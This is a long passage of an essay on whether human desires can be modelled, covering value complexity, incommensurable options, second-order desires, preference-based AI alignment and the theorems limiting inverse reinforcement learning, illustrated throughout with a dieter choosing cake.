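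Yudkowsky measures the complexity of a person's values by the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce every judgement the person would make about which outcomes are better. The moral philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, such as life, knowledge, beauty and friendship. According to *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped to create, nobody could encode that list in one page of Python, because its items don't seem to reduce to one another. The article adds that nobody can establish this for certain without first settling what makes anything valuable.

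Yudkowsky also holds that value is fragile. A future that kept everything people care about except their dislike of boredom might consist of one excellent experience, repeated forever. The harm from leaving out one value seems to depend on how hard a system pursues its goal. If a grocery assistant doesn't know that the dieter dislikes raisins, she gets a loaf she won't enjoy. The disasters in Yudkowsky's examples come from genies and superintelligent machines, which pursue a flawed goal to its limit.

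Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, restates the complexity claim and adds that most values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without noticing. Someone buying an ordinary product may weigh its price, safety, beauty and bulk, the effort of getting it, and a wish to support the seller. Even if she could cut the list to 24 criteria, she couldn't say exactly how elegant the product is, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. The criteria may also interact, so that their scores don't simply add up. Heylighen concludes that nobody can write down a complete utility function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, because no physical computer could evaluate all the combinations.

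He is probably right that nobody can write one by hand. But the dieter can't evaluate all the combinations either. She chooses in a few seconds, with a brain of limited size, and a model of her has to match only what that brain does. Twenty-four criteria form 276 pairs, and a learning system could easily store a weight for each pair, though finding the right weights would take a lot of data. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the complexity of a person's judgements is finite, and he recommended in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that designers have machines learn human values in detail.

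The complexity claim counts against short, handwritten models. It doesn't show that desire is impossible to model, or even that a single number represents it poorly, since a system with millions of parts can still give each option one score.

### Options that no single scale can rank

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a more direct argument against the single score, known as the small-improvement argument. Suppose the dieter can become a lawyer on £50,000 a year or a music teacher on £35,000, and after weeks of thought she cannot say that either career is better. Then the law firm offers another £500. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the extra £500 would make law better than teaching. But she still cannot say which is better, so the careers were not equal, and neither was better. On a scale of numbers, any two options are equal or one is higher, so no such scale can describe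 her view of the two careers.

Chang says that the careers in law and teaching are "on a par", which she distinguishes from being incomparable. A law career on £5,000 a year would clearly be worse than teaching. If the salary rose in steps of £500, it would be strange for one particular step to make the careers incomparable. Chang concludes that we can still compare them, but that the comparison has a fourth possible result besides better, worse and equal.

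Philosophers dispute this. One of the careers may be better, or they may be exactly equal, without the dieter knowing it. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and that hard choices are borderline cases of it. If either explanation is right, a single scale might still capture which career is in fact better. But a machine that predicts her behaviour would have to represent her hesitation, whatever causes it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call such cases preferential gaps and cite experiments in which people turn out to have them. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

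Most machine learning systems allow for some hesitation by assuming that people choose noisily. The usual formula, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to

exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here U(c) is the option's value to the person, E is the average over possible outcomes, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, the formula depends only on the difference between their values.

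This formula fails for the dieter. Suppose she would choose law at £50,000 over teaching about half the time, so the formula must give the two jobs the same value. Suppose also that, given two law jobs identical except that one pays £500 more, she would take the better-paid one 99 times in 100. To fit that, £500 has to add about 4.6 to β × U. But then the formula also predicts that she would choose law at £50,500 over teaching 99 times in 100, when she would still hesitate. No values of β and U fit both choices. The statistician Leonard Savage made much the same point about a child who can't decide between a pony and a bicycle, and still can't decide when someone adds a bell to the bicycle.

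Giving each option two numbers removes the difficulty. Law might score 8 for security and 4 for enjoyment, and teaching 5 and 7. The raise lifts law's security score to 8.1. The better-paid law job now beats the other law job on security and ties on enjoyment, so she prefers it, but it still beats teaching on security and loses on enjoyment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several systems of this kind, including some that give each option a range of values instead of a point. A single number is therefore a poor model of some desires because of incommensurability, the lack of a common measure for different values, but a better model could represent it.

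### Judging one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt illustrated his idea of second-order desires with three drug addicts. One hates his addiction and struggles against it without success. Another is delighted with his and would renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three take the drug, and a record of their choices might show no difference between them.

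The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that people judge desires in two ways. In weak evaluation, such as choosing between an éclair and a mille-feuille, a person asks only which one she feels like eating. In strong evaluation, she asks whether a desire is worthy, and uses words such as "cowardly" or "noble". A dieter evaluates strongly if she thinks that eating cake is a sign of weakness, whether or not she cares about her weight.

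In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that a ranking of options cannot distinguish a person's interests from her principles. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first protests, the second asks which he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says the first, and the second replies that in that case he has nothing to complain about. Anyone who inferred the first boy's tastes from his answer would think he liked small apples. Sen used the word "commitment" for acting on a principle even though it leaves one worse off, and suggested that people also rank their own rankings. A dieter may prefer cake to fruit but wish she preferred fruit.

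Behaviour provides some evidence of these distinctions. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would accept a pill that removed the craving, and the willing one would refuse it. The dieter might ask the grocery assistant to stop offering her cake. A machine with records of such choices could learn something about which desires she endorses, but only if it represented her preferences about her preferences as well as her preferences about food.

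Gary Watson, who distinguished wanting a thing from valuing it, objected that a second-order desire (a desire about one's own desires) is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person really wants. This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to serve a dieter's true self, but a machine could predict how often she will resist cake without solving it.

Taylor also held that the way people describe their desires partly makes those desires what they are. If the dieter comes to think that her nine o'clock craving is really loneliness, it may change into something that a phone call would satisfy. A model of the craving would then describe something that her own thinking alters and, as with other constructed preferences, there may be nothing settled to get right beforehand. This argument comes closer than any other in the debate to showing that a machine cannot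 model desire. But it applies much more to some desires than to others, since hunger after a missed lunch stays much the same however she describes it. Friends can also sometimes guess how a person will come to see herself, and a system might learn to do the same.

### Preferences that circumstances make

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to illustrate what he called adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have. These can be a problem for those who aim to satisfy preferences, because the fox's preferences would be satisfied even though it got no grapes.

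This is much less of a problem for those who want to model preferences. Suppose somebody lowers the vine. A system that had merely copied the fox's past choices would predict that the fox will walk by. A system that represented how failure had put the fox off grapes could predict that it might try them again, or at least that it is more likely to than a fox that never liked grapes. A good model would include the influence of circumstances on preferences.

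Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that preferences can be bad guides even when they are coherent and a whole community regards them as legitimate. Where people treat bribery as normal, a system fitted to local preferences would help its users arrange bribes. People also say they want accurate answers, yet they tend to reward answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI systems to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let people's varied values decide matters within those limits. They assume that machines can learn people's preferences, and worry about what happens when they do. They rely heavily on the history of failed societies, which is weaker evidence about preferences than about institutions, since a society can fail even if most of its members want sensible things.

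### Preferences as the target of alignment

AI researchers use "alignment" for the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. The usual way of doing this, with human feedback, relies on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the underlying outlook as "preferentist", and break it into four theses that they reject:

- People act, more or less, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as they can, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
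- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Only the thesis about how people act bears on modelling desire. The other three are about what people or machines ought to do, and someone could reject them all and still think that a utility function describes the dieter fairly well.

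Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, studied how common this outlook is. They read 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment and scored each on questions such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as measurable. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The sample probably leans towards methods that use preferences, because the researchers drew it from work citing four well-known papers that all describe how to train AI systems with human feedback.

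In their case against describing people in this way, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start with reward functions. The total value of a course of action is usually a sum of separate rewards:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Each term depends only on the situation s and the action a at one moment. Suppose the dieter has promised her sister not to eat cake until Saturday. On Thursday evening the cake, the fridge and the hour are the same as last Thursday, so R assigns the same number to eating a slice, although eating it would now break a promise. Engineers can fix this by adding "has promised" to the description of the situation, but they have to know in advance which parts of her history matter. A utility function over whole sequences of events could include the promise from the start, but it could also fit any behaviour, for instance by assigning 1 to exactly what she did and 0 to everything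 else. This is one reason why inferring wants from behaviour is difficult even in theory.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to expected utility again concerns the dieter's lack of a preference between law and teaching. Defenders of expected utility argue that a person with gaps like this in her preferences is easy to exploit. Suppose the dieter holds the law offer at £50,500. Someone offers to swap it for teaching, and since she has no preference between them, she may agree. He then offers to swap teaching for law at £50,000, and she may agree again. She is now £500 a year worse off, although neither swap went against her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to work by Elliott Thornley and others showing that she can avoid this by never accepting an offer that is worse than one she has already given up. She would then refuse the second swap, and her lack of a preference would not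 lose her any money.

If the designers of a machine that advises her require it to have complete preferences, it must rank law against teaching, and it could steer her towards one of them before she has made up her mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer a system that allows such gaps in its preferences. They propose that developers should align a general assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. They accept that in narrow tasks people are often willing to trade their values against each other, and that a single number may then represent those values well enough. Their proposal still requires modelling, since a good assistant has to know a good deal about what the dieter wants.

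Katia Schwerzmann and Alexander Campolo object to an earlier step. They have argued that machine learning moves authority from rules to examples. When someone had to write down what a machine should do, others could dispute the rule. Developers who train a chatbot on "desired behaviors" instead collect examples of good answers, and the standard stays implicit in the examples they choose. The desires in question are mostly those of the developers and the people who rate answers for them, and may have little to do with what any particular user wants.

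### Thicker models of value

Philosophers call a concept such as "better" thin because it evaluates a thing without describing it. Thick concepts, such as "kind" and "cowardly", do both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps, so that the reasons behind a preference remain visible. A person first evaluates her options under several thick concepts, such as health and loyalty. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave gaps, and finally decides what to do.

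In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose what they call thick models of value. These should separate people's lasting values from impulses and addictions, represent values that people share, and carry over to new situations. They argue that a preference ranking does none of this reliably. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. It also leaves out why she cares about things, for instance that she looks after her health to be there for her children.

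The reasons behind a preference can matter for prediction. Two dieters might refuse cake equally often until June, one to be healthy for her children and the other to fit into a dress for a wedding that month. A system that modeled only their choices would predict that both will keep refusing, while one that also modeled their reasons would predict that the second will start eating cake again after the wedding.

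Edelman and colleagues also criticize stating values in ordinary language, as in a document of principles that developers use to train a chatbot. Text can express thick concepts, but they complain that it does not settle what a value is or how to apply one, so a system that follows a vague principle may produce results nobody wanted. One of their examples is an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. As one alternative, they mention work that describes a value by what a person attends to when she acts on it. This resembles Scanlon's account of desire, though here the attention is supposed to reveal what she values. They describe existing thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

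A thick model also requires somebody to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values that most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love and responsibility, from tastes and fads. If the dieter regards a nightly slice of cake as part of living well, the designers have to decide whether that is a value or a habit. They can ask her, but she may be fooling herself. Preference models avoid this problem only by not making the distinction, which may make them more neutral but also means they treat a craving and a conviction alike.

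### Whether language models already know what people value

Much of the argument about complexity began before language models, when machines could not understand ordinary sentences. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that researchers who had stressed the complexity of value should now be more optimistic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, usually did what he meant rather than what he literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such a system whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's. He concluded that the complexity of value shows only that machines must learn human values, because nobody can write them out by hand.

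Heylighen similarly thinks that language models absorb human values from the statistical patterns in text. These may include some implicit values. Few people write that they want to stay healthy while they lose weight, but many have written complaints about diets that made them ill.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never doubted that a sufficiently advanced machine could predict what people approve of. His point about complexity was about what designers would have to make a machine want. He said a machine could predict human values without being guided by them, and he compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never accused Yudkowsky of thinking that such a machine would fail to understand people. He had also made clear in his original post that he was arguing only that GPT-4 could state human values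 in a form people could use, not that it cared about them. Another critic objected that a system could also consult human values by ringing a random phone number and asking whoever answered. A defender of Barnett replied that a language model, unlike the stranger, can share the whole context of the decision.

Both men accepted that a machine could predict human judgements, but they disagreed about how much that helps to make it safe. Yudkowsky's distinction resembles the earlier one between modelling a desire and having it. A dietitian, for example, may know exactly how much her client wants to be healthy and still sell him a useless pill.

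People in the debate were also somewhat confused about what "human values" meant. If the phrase means what people say when asked, GPT-4 could already approximate it fairly well. Yudkowsky's ideal, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can check a machine's answers against that directly. Barnett took it to be a hope for the best possible outcome, and thought it unreasonable to demand more of a machine than ordinary human judgement.

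Barnett's evidence in 2023 came from ordinary use of GPT-4, and he offered to bet on his prediction about later systems. He was asking about an average person's judgement of better and worse, which is easier to model than one person's desire. A language model may accurately report that people value health, pleasure and keeping promises, yet fail to predict how this dieter weighs them two days before her promise runs out.

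## What can be proved about inferring wants from behaviour

A friend could try to learn how the dieter weighs her promise against the cake by watching what she does on those two evenings. Economists have asked since the 1930s how much an observer can learn this way, and computer scientists took up the question around 2000. Both have proved theorems that cover every possible observer, including machines that nobody has built yet, if the theorems' assumptions hold. Most of the disagreement is about those assumptions, especially the ones about how people choose.

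### From choices to a utility function

Paul Samuelson's proposal to define preferences by choices grew into the theory of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Under this definition, a person's purchases can contradict each other. Suppose one week cake costs £1 a slice and apples cost £2 each, and a dieter spends £5 on one slice and two apples. She could have had two slices and one apple for £4, so she seems to prefer the basket she bought. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £5 on two slices and one apple, although the first basket would have cost her £4. Her choices now imply that she prefers each basket to the other, and no utility function can give both the higher score.

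The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle. If a finite list of purchases contains no circles of any length, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, then some utility function gives each basket she bought at least as high a score as anything else she could have afforded at the time. Afriat's function also has diminishing returns, so no such list could refute the idea that each extra slice adds less to the score than the one before.

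A simpler theorem covers options without prices. If the dieter can compare any two options on a finite list, and her preferences never form a cycle, an observer can score each option by counting how many others she ranks below it. If she prefers cake to ice cream and ice cream to an apple, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Scores of 200, 1 and 0 would fit equally well, because only the order matters. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles reveal more. Suppose she doesn't care whether she gets ice cream for certain or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of cake and a 40 per cent chance of an apple. If the apple scores 0 and the cake scores 1, the ice cream must score 0.6. Only the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This result requires further conditions on how she treats gambles, and she must still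 be able to compare any two options, which she could not do with law and teaching.

These theorems guarantee that some function reproduces the shopper's choices, but not that anything in her head resembles it. Suppose the dieter buys whatever is on a list her sister sends every week. If the sister is consistent, the dieter's purchases will meet Afriat's condition, and the function that fits them will describe the sister's tastes. A contradiction in the purchases also doesn't show that the dieter has no settled wants, since she may have had a craving in the second week that she didn't have in the first.

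### Inverse reinforcement learning

Revealed preference deals with choices between complete options, but people often put up with something now to get what they want later, such as walking to the shop for cake. Reinforcement learning handles sequences of this kind by starting from a reward function and looking for the best policy. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the opposite problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to work out the reward function from the behaviour. Economists had been working on almost the same problem since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both traditions.

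Both groups hope to predict behaviour in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past records are little guide to what Danes would do under a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how they would respond to other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise more revenue, reduce pollution and leave most Danes better off. Denmark would have to change its taxes to test these model predictions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

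Ng and Russell started from the requirement that, in every situation, the action the person takes must do at least as well in the long run as any other. They noticed that a reward function which gives zero to everything always meets this requirement, because every action then does equally well. To avoid this answer, they looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. That rule is sensible, but the researchers chose it rather than inferring it from the behaviour.

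Zero is only the most extreme case. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown that many different reward functions lead to the same best policy. Give every situation s an arbitrary number φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to the next situation s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. This example uses γ = 1 for simplicity. The dieter is on the sofa at nine, and she can eat an apple there or walk to the kitchen and eat cake. The kitchen has a potential of 3, while the sofa and the end of the evening have a potential of 0.

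| Step | Old reward | Added by the potentials | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from the sofa to the kitchen | −1 | 3 − 0 | 2 |
| Eat cake in the kitchen and end the evening | 5 | 0 − 3 | 2 |
| Eat an apple on the sofa and end the evening | 2 | 0 − 0 | 2 |

The trip for cake is worth 4 under both sets of rewards and the apple is worth 2, so she goes for the cake. Her choice stays the same with any potentials, because whatever a plan gains on entering a situation it loses on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting point remains, and it is the same for every plan. The terms still cancel with a discount factor below 1, because the loss comes one step later and shrinks by the same factor as the gain.

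Under the old rewards she dislikes the walk to the kitchen and loves the cake, while under the new ones she enjoys the walk as much as the cake. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for one starting point and one set of rules about what leads to what, this is the only kind of ambiguity apart from rewards in cases that never come up. More data do not help, as Kang (2026) stresses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, because both sets of rewards predict the same behaviour every evening.

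The ambiguity matters once something changes. Suppose two systems have predicted every choice correctly, and then a guest moves the cake to the sofa. The system that learned the old rewards would compare 5 for cake with 2 for the apple and predict cake. The system that learned the new rewards, and assumed that eating cake is still worth 2, would calculate a tie and could only guess.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation, for example that doing nothing is always worth 0. The potentials in the table would give standing idle in the kitchen a reward of −3, so this assumption rules them out. But a dieter may well find it unpleasant to stand beside a cake without eating it. If she does, the assumption is false and distorts the estimates of the other rewards too. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic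 Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats such a convention as a way to pick one reward function from several that explain the behaviour equally well.

Most modern methods also allow for noise, using the Boltzmann formula from the previous section. If cake is worth 2 to the dieter in the long run and an apple 1, the formula with β = 1 has her choosing cake 73 per cent of the time. Economists attribute the other 27 per cent to passing moods that the observer can't see, which sometimes make the apple more appealing. Many computer scientists assume instead that she gets some value from keeping her choices varied. Kang shows that, with matching conventions about scale, the two accounts imply exactly the same probabilities, even though the dieter always takes what she most wants at that moment in the first and takes an apple partly for the sake of variety in the second.

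### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

All of this assumes that the dieter chooses well, apart from random noise. But if she eats cake every night against her better judgement, she is repeating the same mistake, if it is one, and a method that allows only for random errors will infer that she loves cake and cares little about her weight. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's mistakes from its wants, so the method cannot be fixed just by inferring both from what she does.

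They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns wants into actions, with all its errors and biases. Feeding the reward function to the planner produces the policy, π, so p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the dieter would do at home, at her sister's, after a late lunch and in every other situation, and so has nothing left to learn by watching her.

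Even so, at least three accounts fit:

- She wants cake and chooses well. The reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- She wants to avoid cake and chooses perversely. The reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
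- She wants nothing and acts by rote. The reward function gives 0 to everything, and the planner ignores it and follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation.

All three accounts predict cake at nine and ice cream at her sister's, and even fit evenings that will never happen, because Armstrong and Mindermann construct each one from the complete policy. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't settle what she wants. A grocery assistant that accepted the first account would buy cake, one that accepted the second would throw it away, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to do either. Any reward function will fit her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that a helper with no assumptions about the person's rationality has no safe choice, because whatever it does, some possible reward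 function makes its actions at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure simplicity by program length as Yudkowsky does, show that this preference does not rule out perverse planners, even though such planners look contrived. Given any planner and reward function, a short program can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. And someone who has the policy can produce each of the three accounts by adding a few lines. If the shortest program for the dieter's behaviour were a million characters long, each account might need a few hundred more, and no rival could be much shorter.

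Most people would say that she wants cake, wants to be thinner somewhat more, and is weak-willed at nine o'clock. This account is probably a longer program, because it has to specify how weak her will is, on which evenings, and how much it depends on lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes has to include differences like that. Observers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

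The claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture supported by arguments like these. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character. The other result requires fewer assumptions. Any account of a person, including the sensible one, has a mirror image that reverses both the reward function and the planner. In the mirror image, the dieter wants to be fatter and dislikes cake, but consistently acts against both wishes. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour, and the mirror image is longer by little more than two minus signs.

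This mirror image is a particular problem for the test of modelling. Real observers never see a complete policy. If an observer has seen only the dieter's evenings at home and correctly predicts that she will have ice cream at her sister's, that is some evidence that she has a stable want and is not simply following a list. But an observer who thinks she hates sweet things and always acts against her wishes would make the same prediction, and no change of situation can separate that account from its opposite.

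Armstrong also wrote about the result on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, where some readers thought he had overstated its importance. One commenter said he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed enough to reject any account on which he wanted to be stabbed. He argued that a few natural assumptions like this would exclude most of the absurd possibilities. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurdity is easy to exclude, but said that a vast number of other accounts would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. A list of examples long enough to exclude them all, he said, would amount to writing out the person's wants by hand. He added that he wanted to find the assumptions that would make inverse reinforcement learning work, not to abandon it.

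The commenter seems to me to be right about perversity and rote, since hardly anyone would object to the assumption that people usually try to get what they want. But that assumption does much less to settle the dispute about the dieter. Some will say that cake is her weakness and others that she has reasonably decided that life is short, but both sides agree that she usually tries to get what she wants.

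Another example in Armstrong's post suggests that knowing how a person works inside may not be enough to tell what they want. A simple machine, whose whole program is known, presses one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses another. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch coerces it, perhaps it wants to press the second and the switch frees it, or perhaps the switch changes what it wants. Similarly, if the dieter takes a drug that dulls her appetite and stops eating cake, the drug may have suppressed one of her desires or released another. Both descriptions predict that she will leave the cake alone.

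### Unknown beliefs and unsettled tastes

Even if an observer knew what someone wanted, predicting her behaviour in new circumstances would still require knowing what she believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for an agent that always chooses what it believes best and whose beliefs about the effects of its choices are correct in the environment where it was observed.

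In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects how well the patients do. The observer sees the treatments, the blood pressure readings and the results. The system then has to treat people who are also taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two theories of how the treatments work fit everything the observer has seen, because the earlier patients whose blood pressure was naturally at that level may differ from people who reached it with a drug. Under the first theory, treatment A will now succeed with 80 per cent of patients and treatment B with 20 per cent. Under the second, A will succeed with 40 per cent and B with 80 per cent. The observer can't tell which theory the system has adopted, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

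Bellot and colleagues also work out exactly when an observer can rule out at least one choice. This tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the old data. Their agents are idealised, whereas people often hold false beliefs even about familiar things, which presumably makes them harder to predict. The result also affects how to judge a machine's mistakes. A machine that wrongly predicts what the dieter will do at her sister's house may have correctly inferred that she likes ice cream, but not that she thinks her sister has run out.

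A person's patience is another unknown. Say a slice of cake is worth 5 to the dieter. If being thinner next year is worth 20 to her, but she counts next year's pleasures at a fifth of their value, that comes to 4, and she eats the cake. She makes the same choice if being thinner is worth only 8 and she counts next year at half, which also comes to 4. According to Rawat and Rust, behaviour alone does not determine rewards, beliefs and discounting together. Researchers have recovered tennis players' beliefs about where to serve, but they already knew the reward, since the players were trying to win.

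Choices in an experiment can reveal more than choices in everyday life. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) includes a proof that an observer who knows how often a person picks each option, from every possible pair of options, can recover both the person's utility function (up to the zero point and unit) and the range of beliefs she is likely to have when she chooses. The observer first offers her choices between guaranteed outcomes, such as cake or ice cream already on the table, where her beliefs make no difference. Once these choices show how much she likes each outcome, her choices between bets reveal what she believes. If she often passes up a voucher for the better bakery, for instance, she probably suspects that it is closed. The proof assumes that she always picks the best option given her beliefs, so it does not cover a dieter with a weak will. It also requires her choices from every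 possible pair, and nobody can offer a person that many.

People may also not yet know what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out which films she likes, while a recommendation system observes her choices but not her enjoyment. They first assume only that she eventually does about as well as if she had known her favourite genre from the start. The system can then learn which genre she likes best by assuming it is the one she chose last, but they prove that it cannot reliably learn the rest of her reward function. If she tries a few genres and settles on thrillers, her choices don't reveal whether she likes comedies nearly as much or can hardly bear them.

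Their second viewer never settles on one genre. She chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, and her estimates of how much she likes each genre gradually become accurate. Suppose she ends up choosing thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and horror films 10 per cent. If β is 1, she must value thrillers ln(60/30), or about 0.69, more than comedies, and comedies ln(30/10), or about 1.10, more than horror films. So the system learns how much she likes the other genres from the evenings when she doesn't choose her favourite. This works only if the formula is right and the system knows β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave some related questions as conjectures. In all their cases, the viewer also has a true reward function to discover, and people who construct their preferences as they go may not have one.

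### Whether finding a human-like model is feasible

Even if a correct model of a person exists, finding it may take too long. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that no one can feasibly build a system with human-like thinking by learning from examples of what people do. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on human behaviour in every kind of situation and can use any machine learning method, including those not yet invented. She must find a program below a certain length that picks behaviour a human might show, noticeably better than chance. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, but prove that finding one is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a time that stays manageable as the problems grow, and most computer scientists think none exists.

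The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which other researchers have shown to be hard. Someone receives examples and a promise that either a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does better than guessing, and must say which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a learning machine that always worked, she could give it the examples and see whether it found a program that beat chance. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is too hard to solve, so the machine cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys", and that even one coherent part of the human mind is out of reach.

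Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof doesn't support this. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that Dr Ingenia's machine needs to learn only from human behaviour, while the proof requires it to learn from any examples that a computer could quickly generate. Those include examples that a cryptographic code has scrambled, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. He also argues that the same proof would show that a machine can't learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, although machines do this well. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is easy. Learning works in these cases because the data have a structure that suits the method.

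I think Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, because a problem can be hard in general and easy in the cases that matter. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people, and he says a better proof might exist if somebody could define human-like behaviour precisely. Van Rooij and colleagues say the success of current chatbots is compatible with their theorem, because the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. Even if Guerzhoy were wrong, the theorem would not directly rule out a model of a person's wish for cake, which is a much smaller target than all of human thinking.

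*How Hard is Cognitive Science?*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, made a related argument about psychology. It argued that working out the process behind someone's behaviour would remain difficult even with complete and error-free observations, as Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) explains. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Several answers fit the behaviour equally well, so unlimited computing power would not help.

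### Ways round the limits, and what they cost

Observers can watch a person in several environments. If the dieter sometimes has cake within reach and sometimes has to walk for it, her choices reveal whether she likes the walk. For a person who chooses perfectly, watching her in enough different environments removes the ambiguity from potentials. Seeing her with different people can also help. If she buys a cake to share with a friend, she may want to eat it or to please him. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proves that such motives cannot be separated unless observers see people in several groups, even if the observers know how altruistic everyone is. Someone has to arrange this variety or wait for it, and it doesn't help with mistakes, because the perverse dieter behaves perversely everywhere.

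Another approach is to build in particular biases that psychologists have already studied. Owain Evans and colleagues did this with people's tendency to overvalue what they can have immediately, and estimated the strength of the bias together with the preferences. A system that accounted for this bias might infer that a dieter who buys cake at the counter, but never orders it a week ahead, wants to be thinner. *More Than Irrational* (2025) tests a related idea on simulated agents, each with a cognitive limit set by a number between 0 and 1. A program estimated this number from their actions, and after 78 steps its average error had fallen by 95 per cent. But it had trouble distinguishing some middling values, since agents with different limits sometimes acted alike. These agents also had exactly the kind of limit that the program was built to estimate, whereas people have many biases at once,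 and no one has a full list of them.

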